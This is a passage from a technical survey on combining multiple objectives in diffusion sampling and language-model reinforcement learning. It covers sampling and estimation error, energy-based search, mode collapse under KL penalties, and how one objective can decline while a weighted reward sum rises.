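| One object at a fixed location, plus 0 to 4 others at random | 1 to 5 objects at random locations | Works beyond five objects, with visible flaws |

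The first two rows combine the same models, so the background alone accounts for the difference. In the first row, objects begin to shadow or hide one another as the scene fills up, so the blocks of pixels stop being independent. The last row uses the Bayes composition, like the second, but its images are cluttered. If many locations each hold an object independently, requiring an object at one location hardly changes the rest of the image, and the training images as a whole closely resemble the ideal background. This may explain why the Bayes composition often succeeded in earlier work with ordinary pictures, which usually contain many objects.

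The features don't have to be blocks of pixels. If the condition holds after some reversible change of variables, the formula gives the right distribution in those variables, even if nobody knows what they are. In a large image generator, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave odd results, presumably because both prompts determine the subject of the picture.

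This broader guarantee covers only the distribution, and standard denoising may still fail to draw samples from it, as a colour test showed. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in their amount of blue. They combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose amount of blue was similar to the background's, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. In theory every pair has a correct combined distribution, but neither standard denoising nor more elaborate samplers could sample from it for the failing pairs. In a simpler test with coloured squares, adding red and yellow only ever produced a single yellow square.

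### Sampling error and estimation error

A bad result can therefore come from the sampler, even if the formula is right. It can also come from the learned functions. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, measure the two causes separately. Let $P_\star$ be the result of combining the true distributions exactly, $P_\theta$ the result of combining the learned ones exactly, and $\tilde P$ the distribution that the sampler really produces. For any distance $d$ between distributions,

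$$d(\tilde P, P_\star) \;\le\; \underbrace{d(\tilde P, P_\theta)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{d(P_\theta, P_\star)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Summing gradients at each step causes sampling error because it multiplies distributions that already contain noise. A correct sampler would multiply the distributions first and then add noise to the product.

Two Gaussians centred on zero show how large the error can be. Give them variances of 0.1 and 10, and weights of one half. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions, where a precision is 1 divided by the variance, so the true product has a variance of

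$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{0.1} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{10}} = \frac{1}{5.05} \approx 0.2.$$

Soiffer and colleagues prove that the naive method, in its deterministic form, gives the weighted geometric mean of the variances instead:

$$0.1^{1/2} \times 10^{1/2} = 1.$$

The variance is five times too large, although both gradients are exact. The error is already visible halfway through sampling, when the noise has changed every original variance $v$ to $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12$. The two Gaussians then have variances of 0.55 and 5.5, and multiplying them gives a variance of 1, whereas adding the same noise to the true product gives 0.6. The summed gradient is correct once all the noise is gone, but by then the sampler has followed wrong directions for most of the way. With variances of $\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the naive variance is too large by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon^2)/(2\varepsilon)$,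 which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Feynman–Kac correction, a method from 2025, tries to repair sampling error. It runs a group of candidate samples, called particles, side by side. At each step it estimates how far the summed gradient has moved the particles away from the product of the noisy distributions, and gives each particle a weight to compensate. It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. If the weights $w_a$ in the sum add up to 1, the correction depends on

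$$g_t(x) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Big(\sum_a w_a \lVert s_a(x)\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_a w_a s_a(x) \Big\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $s_a$ is the gradient of model $a$ at that noise level and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. Under factorized conditionals this quantity is exactly zero, because there is no sampling error to correct. Learned gradients never meet the condition perfectly, however. What remains of $g_t$ is then estimation noise, and the method copies and drops particles on the basis of that noise.

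Soiffer and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional Gaussians. One distribution had a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other had the reverse. By changing the background, they could make the correct result either narrow in both directions, which kept it where training data were plentiful, or wide in both. In the widest case, a typical point of the correct result lies about three units from zero in each direction. That is about three standard deviations out in each model's narrow direction, so the training data for either model included few such points.

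The next table gives the distance between the generated samples and the correct distribution, averaged over 30 training runs. Lower is better. The learned gradients come from one model trained on 10,000 examples.

| Case | Exact gradients, 1 particle | Exact gradients, 256 particles | Learned gradients, 1 particle | Learned gradients, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized, inside the training data | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
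| Not factorized, inside the training data | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Factorized, outside the training data | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.395 | 2.821 |
| Not factorized, outside the training data | 0.638 | 0.082 | 0.852 | 2.832 |

With a single particle the correction has no effect, so those columns show plain summing. In the last row, using 256 particles reduced the distance by almost 90% when the gradients were exact, but more than tripled it when they were learned. The correction selects the particles that score highest under the learned functions, including those that score well only because the functions are wrong. Where there is training data, these errors are small enough for the correction to help.

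### Separate models and shared models

The model in that table learned all three distributions with one set of parameters. Reward models are usually separate networks, so a second set of runs is closer to them. Soiffer and colleagues trained a different model for each distribution and repeated the tests. The separate models were about as accurate on their own data, but their combinations were usually worse. These are the distances outside the training data, again with 10,000 examples:

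| Test | Shared, 1 particle | Separate, 1 particle | Shared, 256 particles | Separate, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized Gaussians | 0.39 | 0.76 | 2.82 | 4.74 |
| Gaussians, not factorized | 0.85 | 0.89 | 2.83 | 4.42 |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | 3.96 | 3.85 | 2.67 | 1.36 |

Sharing parameters may constrain the network in a way that limits estimation error outside the training data. The evidence favours sharing but doesn't establish a general rule, because the mixtures are an exception and the results for separate models varied greatly between training runs.

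More data gave limited improvement. For the factorized Gaussians with separate models and one particle, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 reduced the distance from 1.18 to 0.76. With 256 particles, the same increase brought no improvement.

The same team also trained models on generated pictures of living rooms, to combine a couch with either a framed painting or a coffee table. When many training pictures showed both objects, plain summing usually produced the couch and painting together, and the correction with 16 particles fixed most of the omissions. Plain summing often failed to show both the couch and the table, which compete for floor space, but the correction helped there too. When only 1.7% of the training pictures showed both objects, the couch and table never appeared together. The couch or the painting often appeared without the other, and using more particles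 made the pictures more warped.

The missing objects are weaker evidence than they seem. Soiffer and colleagues describe the target as consisting almost entirely of rooms with both objects, but their stated proportions imply otherwise. Each training set in this version is 95% one kind of room (empty, couch only or second object only) and 1.7% each of the three other kinds, including rooms with both. Multiplying the two object distributions and dividing by the background gives rooms with both objects a weight of

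$$\frac{1.7\% \times 1.7\%}{1.7\%} = 1.7\%,$$

while rooms with only a couch get $95\% \times 1.7\% / 1.7\% = 95\%$, and so do rooms with only the second object. After rescaling, fewer than 1% of the correct samples would show both. A lone couch may thus be a correct sample, although a warped one is not. The Gaussian tests, where the correct answer is known exactly, carry most of the weight.

Averaging several models can reduce estimation error, because independent errors partly cancel. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained several diffusion models on the same data and averaged their gradients. The average was slightly more accurate by the measure used in training, but the images hardly improved. On pictures of faces, an average of four models didn't beat the best single one. They expect that adding the gradients instead would usually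 fail, because the totals would fall outside the normal range for each noise level.

### Search in a landscape of summed energies

Three years earlier, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, had attributed the poor results to the sampler alone. They identified the mismatch between noise and multiplication and found that a better sampler improved the results without any change to the models. They trained on scenes with one to five shapes and then asked for one to five cubes at given locations. The correct images therefore stayed within the range of the training data, where estimation error was unlikely to show, which helps explain why they blamed only the sampler.

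Their remedy was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The simplest version they used, Langevin dynamics, moves a short distance along the gradient and then adds noise. At each noise level, they took several of these steps with the product of the noisy distributions as the target, and only then lowered the noise. These intermediate targets differ from the distributions that correct denoising would pass through, but the final target, at zero noise, is the right product.

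They also trained networks that output an energy and not only its gradient. A sampler can then compare the energy before and after a step and reject some steps that make the image less probable. Their best method combined this check with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the moving point momentum. The table gives the percentage of the energy-based model's images that have every cube in the right place.

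| Sampler | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 4 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard denoising | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Langevin steps, no check | 81.3 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| Hamiltonian steps with check | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

The best sampler gained 20.6 points over standard denoising with one cube, where there is nothing to combine, and 21.7 points with five cubes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better sampling in general rather than from fixing a problem specific to sums. However, this sampling can take five times as long, and energy-based networks need about twice the memory and computation.

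MCMC is used to draw a fair sample from a distribution. Many problems instead call for one answer that satisfies every constraint, which means finding the lowest total energy. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, studied this with puzzles, including one where eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. They used a single solved board to train a network to give valid rows a low energy, then applied that network to every row, column and diagonal and summed the energies.

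The difficulty is that the total can have many local minima, which are arrangements that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Parallel Energy Minimization, their method for escaping these traps, also uses a group of particles. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the total energy of every particle.
2. It resamples the group, so that particles with low energy multiply and those with high energy tend to disappear.
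3. It adds noise to spread the copies out.
4. It moves each particle downhill along the gradient.

On a smaller board with four queens, standard denoising and the MCMC samplers succeeded in 5 to 12 of 100 attempts. Parallel Energy Minimization succeeded in 99 with eight particles. On the full board, it succeeded in 9 of 100 attempts with eight particles and 97 with 1,024, while the best competing neural solver succeeded in 41.

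The result depended on both the search and a part of the network's training that directly compared valid arrangements with invalid ones. Without that part of the training, the same search with 1,024 particles solved 6 boards instead of 97.

Oarga and Du also tested logic puzzles made of many clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. The model learned from single clauses and was then refined on whole puzzles. It solved 91 of 100 puzzles with 91 clauses each and 43 of 100 with 218 clauses each, although its answers to the larger puzzles violated less than one clause on average. So a total can be very close to its best possible value while one of its terms fails completely.

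Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, argue that one should prevent the traps instead of searching around them. Their example has a single variable $y$ between −2 and 2 and two energies:

$$f_1(y) = (y^2-1)^2, \qquad f_2(y) = \alpha (y-1)^2.$$

The first energy is zero at both 1 and −1, so either value satisfies it. The second is lowest at 1, so 1 is the best value for the sum. But with $\alpha = 0.1$, the sum has a second valley near −0.95, where its value is about 0.39 instead of zero. A method that starts at −1 and only moves downhill will stop in that valley. The valley disappears once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, so the relative weights determine both which answer is best and whether a simple search can find it.

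A convex function never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also a global one. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. Roketlishvili and colleagues therefore use networks built so that their energy is convex in the answer. They let the answer take fractional values, such as 0.7 of a queen on a square, find the minimum of the summed energy, and round it to a definite answer.

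This method solved all 100 sampled boards with eight queens, using 64 starting points and 50 steps from each. The published figure for Parallel Energy Minimization is 97, but its public code solved only 75 in the paper's own run. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must have different colours, the method left fewer conflicts in all eight families of graphs. In one dense family, the average fell from 34.8 conflicts to 1.8. On the smaller logic puzzles, it did slightly worse, satisfying 99.6% of clauses against 99.85%.

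Convexity guarantees the best fractional answer, but rounding that answer can still make it invalid. In two of the graph families, neither method found a single valid colouring. Convexity also restricts what an energy can express. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. So if two very different answers are both good, every blend of them must also count as good, which is false for many problems.

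### From image models to language models

The formula that Bradley and colleagues analysed carries over exactly to language models, with the reference policy as the background. The optimal policy for a plain sum of rewards multiplies the single-reward policies together and divides out the extra copies of the reference policy. The counterpart of their condition is that the rewards are independent of one another among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. When this holds, the optimal policy for the sum gives each reward the same distribution of scores as training on that reward alone.

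Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are correct and half are tidy, independently of each other. Correctness and tidiness are each worth 2 points, and $\beta$ is 1. Training on correctness alone makes 88% of the answers correct. Training on the sum also makes 88% correct, and it makes 88% tidy, so adding the tidiness objective doesn't reduce correctness, or vice versa.

The sleeping-medicine example lacks this independence, because the details that make one answer the most helpful also make it harmful. When training uses helpfulness alone, 93% of responses have a helpfulness score of at least 2, but only 78% do when training uses the sum. Developers can look for such conflicts before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and checking whether one reward predicts another.

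Summed reward models are subject to the same kind of estimation error, though its size may differ. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and maximising a sum favours responses that score highly on every reward. Such responses may be rare in the data for each reward, just as points far out in both directions were rare for the two Gaussians. Training for longer is then like using more particles, because both select more strongly for whatever the learned functions rate highly, including what they rate highly by mistake. DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards only in the last 400 steps fits this pattern. Whether the advantage of shared parameters also applies to reward models is more speculative. It would be worth comparing one reward model that has several outputs with several separate reward models, but results for the gradients of diffusion models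 can't show which would work better.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have the sampling error that comes from adding gradients of partly noised samples, because the reward applies to a finished response. It therefore doesn't need MCMC or Feynman–Kac correction to fix that error.

A similar fault arises when finished policies are combined by multiplying their next-word probabilities. Suppose two policies each begin with "yes" or "no" equally often. They continue "no" in the same way, but have no continuations of "yes" in common. Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses leaves only those that begin with "no". Multiplying word by word still gives "yes" half the time, and then there is no continuation that both policies allow.

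The work on local minima applies to language-model training mostly by analogy. The KL-penalised objective has a single peak as a function of the policy's probabilities, whatever the rewards are, and ideal training can shift probability directly from one response to any other. But real training adjusts a network's parameters using responses the policy writes, so a good response that it almost never writes gets almost no reinforcement. Sampling many responses to each prompt helps, much as using more particles helps when minimising an energy. Convex energies have no obvious equivalent for text, because there is no text halfway between two texts.

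Oarga and Du solved 57 of 100 logic puzzles by adding up energies trained only on single clauses. After they trained the summed energy further on complete solutions, they solved 91. A developer could try the same with separately trained reward models, by collecting overall judgements of responses that already have a high total reward and using them to adjust all the models together.

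## Mode collapse: why adding objectives narrows the output

If someone asks a language model to name a new café, hundreds of names would do. After reinforcement learning, the model may suggest the same one almost every time. This is mode collapse. Unlike with a degenerate optimum, the surviving responses may all be good, so nobody can detect the problem from a single response. (Researchers also use "collapse" for the loss of distinct advantage values during training, which is a separate fault.)

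*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that responses became steadily more alike in meaning and style as reward rose. This loss of variety matters most when people draw many responses to the same prompt. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), training on automatically checked answers often makes a single attempt more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts will solve a problem.

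One measure of variety is the effective number of responses, $\exp\big(-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)\big)$, which is the exponential of the entropy. It equals 4 for four equally likely responses and approaches 1 as probability concentrates on a single response.

### How adding rewards sharpens a distribution

Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions, so the product of $n$ Gaussians that each have variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$, even if their centres differ.

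Adding rewards can make the optimal policy favor one response over another more strongly. Suppose four reward models each score one answer 0.5 higher than another, the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With one reward, the optimal policy has odds of $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or 2.7 to 1, in favor of the higher-scoring answer. With all four, the odds are $e^{2/0.5}$, or 55 to 1, the same as with one reward at $\beta = 0.125$. Summing $n$ identical rewards is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $n$, so a developer who adds an objective and changes nothing else may also be weakening the KL penalty.

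Real reward models agree only partly. Take many pairs of responses, and suppose that each reward's score gap averages zero over these pairs, with standard deviation $s$. If the gaps of any two rewards have correlation $\rho$, the gap in the sum has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

For four rewards and $\beta = 0.5$, this gives:

| Correlation between rewards | Typical gap in the sum | Value of β at which one reward has the same effect |
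|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 4.0 s | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 s | 0.16 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.0 s | 0.25 |
| −1/3 (the gaps cancel) | 0 | no finite value |

Agreement among rewards justifies more confidence only if they are right for different reasons. Four reward models trained on similar comparisons may all overrate long answers, and their sum counts that mistake four times. Averaging the rewards restores the original scale only if they are identical. If the four rewards are unrelated, their average has a typical gap of $0.5s$, half that of a single reward, so the optimal policy stays closer to the reference than it would with one reward.

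Rewards that disagree can flatten the distribution. If one reward favours an answer by 0.5 and another disfavours it by 0.5, the two cancel and the odds return to those of the reference policy. In the sleeping-medicine example, the effective number of responses is 2.3 under either reward alone and 2.8 under their sum, so adding the second reward widened the output.

Adding objectives can also narrow the output because fewer responses satisfy all of them. If five independent checks each pass half of the reference policy's responses, only one response in 32 passes all five. A developer who wants all five qualities has asked for this narrowing. Sharpening is harder to justify when it turns small differences between good responses into large differences in probability.

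The effect also depends on the training algorithm. DeepSeek's algorithm measures rewards in standard deviations, so adding four identical rewards, which multiplies every total by four, trains the policy exactly as one reward would. The comparison with a lower $\beta$ applies to algorithms that use the raw total.

### Why full support does not prevent collapse

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to preserve variety, and Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) offer a proof that it prevents mode collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them. Their proof starts from the closed-form optimum, whose exponential factor is never zero, so every action possible under the reference policy keeps some probability. They conclude that the error-writing model can't collapse onto one action or a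 small set of actions.

The mathematics is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate the odds for a reward gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, a common setting. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely, so in practice the other will never appear. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best actions as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero.

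Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because at any $\beta$ the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded answers. If the reference policy gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another with the same reward, so does the optimal policy.

If the rarer response has the higher reward, it overtakes the common one once $\beta$ falls below

$$\frac{\text{difference in reward}}{\text{difference in log reference probability}}.$$

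In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, these differences were 0.25 and 1.9, so the switch should occur at $\beta \approx 0.13$. The trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Summing four copies of that reward would move the switch to 0.53. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy would favour the common response with one copy and the rare response with four.

The same team trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. They tried several values of $\beta$, and in all but one of the standard runs the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. The optimum keeps the original odds, so it can't account for the runs that ended on 2, and the training process must have contributed.

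Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every response that scores above a chosen threshold. Let $z$ be the response above the threshold that is most probable under the reference policy. Any other response $y$ above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The bonus exactly offsets the lower reference probability of $y$, so every response above the threshold has the same probability under the new optimum. With MARA, many runs of the number task came close to an even split. On creative requests, MARA produced an average of 4.1 to 4.6 functionally distinct answers, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 4.0 for DeepSeek's algorithm. A measure of differences in meaning did not improve.

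### When the policy cannot match the target

Collapse can also occur when the optimal policy is broad. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution.

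In Dymetman's toy experiment, an output is a string of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings are valid. The policy generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so the third symbol can't depend directly on the first. The policy can output 000 every time, which is always valid, but it can't cover all nine valid strings without also producing invalid ones.

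At $\beta = 0.02$, the trained policies produced valid strings 99.6% of the time, averaged over eight reference models. Their mean entropy was 0.23, or an effective number of about 1.3 strings. In the example Dymetman describes in most detail, the target distribution has an effective number of about 7. The trained policies' average distance from the target was 0.70, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Other policies with the same restriction averaged 0.36, so training produced a much worse match than the policy could have achieved.

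The policy collapses because the KL penalty for doing so is small. A policy that always writes one string has a KL divergence equal to minus the logarithm of that string's reference probability. If all 27 strings are equally likely, this is about 3.3, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.07. Giving up all variety therefore lowers the score no more than a seven-point drop in validity would. A policy that Dymetman fitted to cover the target as well as possible was valid only 43% of the time, so it scores far lower.

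If the policy can match its target, it can reach high validity without such a small $\beta$. Starting from a reference policy that is valid 10% of the time, Dymetman's formula gives a $\beta$ of 0.23 for 90% validity and about 0.15 for 99%. He suggests choosing the validity rate first and calculating $\beta$ from it.

Training at low $\beta$ collapsed even when the policy could see both earlier symbols and therefore match the target, so inability to represent the target isn't the only cause. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse.

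In larger models, too, the penalty can be small even if the policy drops many good responses. If the policy drops responses that make up half of the reference probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger penalties on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, continuing training from the model's best point, just before its scores on competition problems began to fall. Values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. A higher $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence used in the penalty but had much less effect on the reverse divergence, which is large when the policy drops responses that the reference would give. Adding one correct response from the reference policy to each training group stabilised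 the scores.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed sudden drops in accuracy late in training under five training recipes, two of which penalized moving away from the reference. They attribute the drops to the model losing solution methods it needed for other problems. They also prove that, in a simplified model of training, nearly all the probability goes to one method if its reward lead is large enough relative to $\beta$.

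### Why common answers become more common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way training reinforces sampled responses. They group responses by outcome, such as the final answer to a puzzle. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. In an idealised model of training without a penalty,

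$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j.$$

Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another correct answer has 20%, and a wrong answer has 40%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Their terms in the equation are then 0.16 and 0.08. The first correct answer's lead over the second grows, although it is no better, because the policy samples it twice as often and training therefore reinforces it twice as often.

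A KL penalty changes the objective and its optimum, and it prevented collapse in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct ones approach zero. Still, this feedback could explain why the runs with 1 and 2 lost an answer that would remain at the optimum.

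The proposed remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. In practice, the algorithm estimates that probability from a group of sampled responses. If six of eight responses say 1 and two say 2, and all are correct, their rewards become $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and $1/0.25 = 4$. Each answer then receives a total of 8. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards:

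$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with many correct answers, using a KL penalty in every run. The table gives the share of all correct answers that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | DeepSeek's algorithm | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
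| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as the team varied the group size and the minimum probability used in the division.

The evidence from molecule design is weaker. In one task, the new method found 100 good molecules in 773 evaluations, while the standard program had not found that many after 5,000. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, the standard program needed only about 1,430 evaluations, so part of the new method's advantage may come from a weak baseline.

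The method also requires outcomes that repeat. If eight essays all differ, each has a frequency of one eighth, and the scaling multiplies every reward by eight. To use it on open-ended text, a developer first has to decide which responses count as the same.

### From one reward to several

None of these experiments varied the number of rewards in a sum. Dymetman used a single validity check. Huang, Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, as did Huang, Xu and Li. Sinha and colleagues used one final reward per outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained on one reward at a time, although their molecule score combined binding strength with ease of synthesis. The experiments therefore show that collapse doesn't require a sum. The claim that adding rewards can make it worse rests on the algebra of score gaps. A direct test would train with one, two and four rewards at the same $\beta$,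 then repeat the runs with every total reward rescaled to the same spread. If rescaling removed the extra narrowing, the larger scale of the sum would be the cause.

Summing objectives can also remove variety when people want different things. Suppose half the users score a formal answer 3 and a casual one 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone scores a neutral answer 2. The formal and casual answers each average 1.5, so training on the average favours the neutral one, which is nobody's first choice. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard training on several possible reward functions often ends in such average behaviour. It proposes scoring sets of responses against randomly drawn reward functions, using something other than a plain average. For example, if each user's score for a pair were their score for the better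 response, a pair with one formal and one casual answer would earn 3 from every user.

Remedies for mode collapse under a single reward can fail when applied to a sum of rewards. MARA spreads probability evenly over all responses that score at or above a threshold. In the earlier example of a risky request, full compliance and refusal each total 5 at equal weights, and the careful partial answer totals 4. With a threshold of 5, MARA would give the two unacceptable responses equal probability and the acceptable one less.

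Inverse probability scaling turns the sum into a mixture, because probabilities proportional to $r_1 + r_2$ are a weighted average of those proportional to each reward alone. In the sleeping-medicine example, the totals of 4, 3, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%, so the sensible answer gets 40%, compared with 57% under the ordinary optimum. The method also needs a meaningful zero, which preference comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to every total would leave the ordinary optimum unchanged but raise the probability of the dangerously wrong dose from 0% to 20%.

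Developers can instead make variety another objective, for example by adding a bonus for entropy. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such a bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle, but reduced them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the bonus helps when problems have many correct solutions, but that otherwise the loss in correctness outweighs the benefit. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a quality reward by a diversity score, partly because the two have different scales, so adding them can lead the model to prioritise one over the other.

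## Neglect: why one objective declines while the total rises

A weighted sum can rise while one of its terms falls, as long as the other terms gain more than it loses. Lu and Jiang saw this when they trained a small language model to solve competition mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely, with equal weights on the three objectives. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while clarity and conciseness ended close to 1.

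Neglect, unlike a degenerate optimum, is defined by how scores change during training, and a falling score doesn't by itself mean training went wrong. If the gains outweigh the loss under the chosen weights, the developer got the trade-off those weights specify, and the remedy is to change them. If the policy could have reached a higher total without the loss, training failed to maximize the total. Telling these cases apart requires comparing totals as well as tracking the objective that fell.

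### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang analyse one small update on the total $s$. They use the KL-penalised objective with the current policy $p$ as the reference and a step size $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, so the updated policy has the familiar exponential form:

$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\eta s}]}.$$

If $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, and dividing by the denominator gives

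$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\big(1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the current average total. Responses with an above-average total gain probability and the rest lose it. To find the effect on objective $m$, multiply both sides by its reward $r_m(y)$ and add up over all responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m]\,\bar s\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_m, s).$$

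The objective rises if its covariance with the total is positive, meaning that responses that score above average on the objective also tend to have an above-average total. If the covariance is negative, the objective falls. The total never falls in such an update, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

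$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The first part always helps the objective, but it is small if the objective has a low weight or if the policy's responses hardly differ on it. A reward with a narrow range has the same disadvantage as a low weight. The second part is negative if responses that do well on the other objectives tend to do badly on this one. Both parts depend on what the policy currently writes, so the sign can change during training.

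Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that produces only two responses. Here is their case with invented numbers and weights of one third each.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, rambling, correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Short, tidy, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Suppose the policy writes the correct response 80% of the time. The covariance between accuracy and the total is

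$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0) \times (0.33 - 0.67) = -0.053.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the law predicts that one update lowers accuracy by 0.0053, and the exact decrease is 0.0054. After 100 updates, accuracy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.125, while the total has risen from 0.40 to 0.625.

Maximizing the weighted total requires this decline, because the wrong response has the higher total. A second example adds a third response that is short, tidy and correct, with a total of 1. The policy starts out writing it 1% of the time and the long correct one 79% of the time. Accuracy again falls at first, reaching 0.47 after 66 updates, but it recovers as the policy shifts to the third response and is back at 0.80 after about 131. The covariance is negative at the start in both examples, so we can't use it to tell whether maximizing the total requires the decline. A real policy that never happened to write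 the third response would not recover.

Practical algorithms often use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a word's probability. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

### What happened in training

The experiments covered nine models from six families, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, including the plain weighted sum, a method that adjusts the weights during training, and Lagrangian training, which derives the weights from required levels. The other four work on the gradients.

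Almost all the rewards are simple rules. The clarity reward requires a marked final answer and visible steps. The conciseness reward is 1 if a response is shorter than the average of all responses so far in that training run, so the threshold falls as responses get shorter. The table shows results with equal weights on six datasets for versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

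| Dataset | Main objective at risk | Start | End | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.36 | Length 989 → 113 |
| IFEval, following explicit instructions | Helpfulness | about 0.76 | 0.72 | Instructions followed: +0.19 |
| MBPP, short programs | Share passing tests | 0.57 | 0.42 | Length 73 → 19 |
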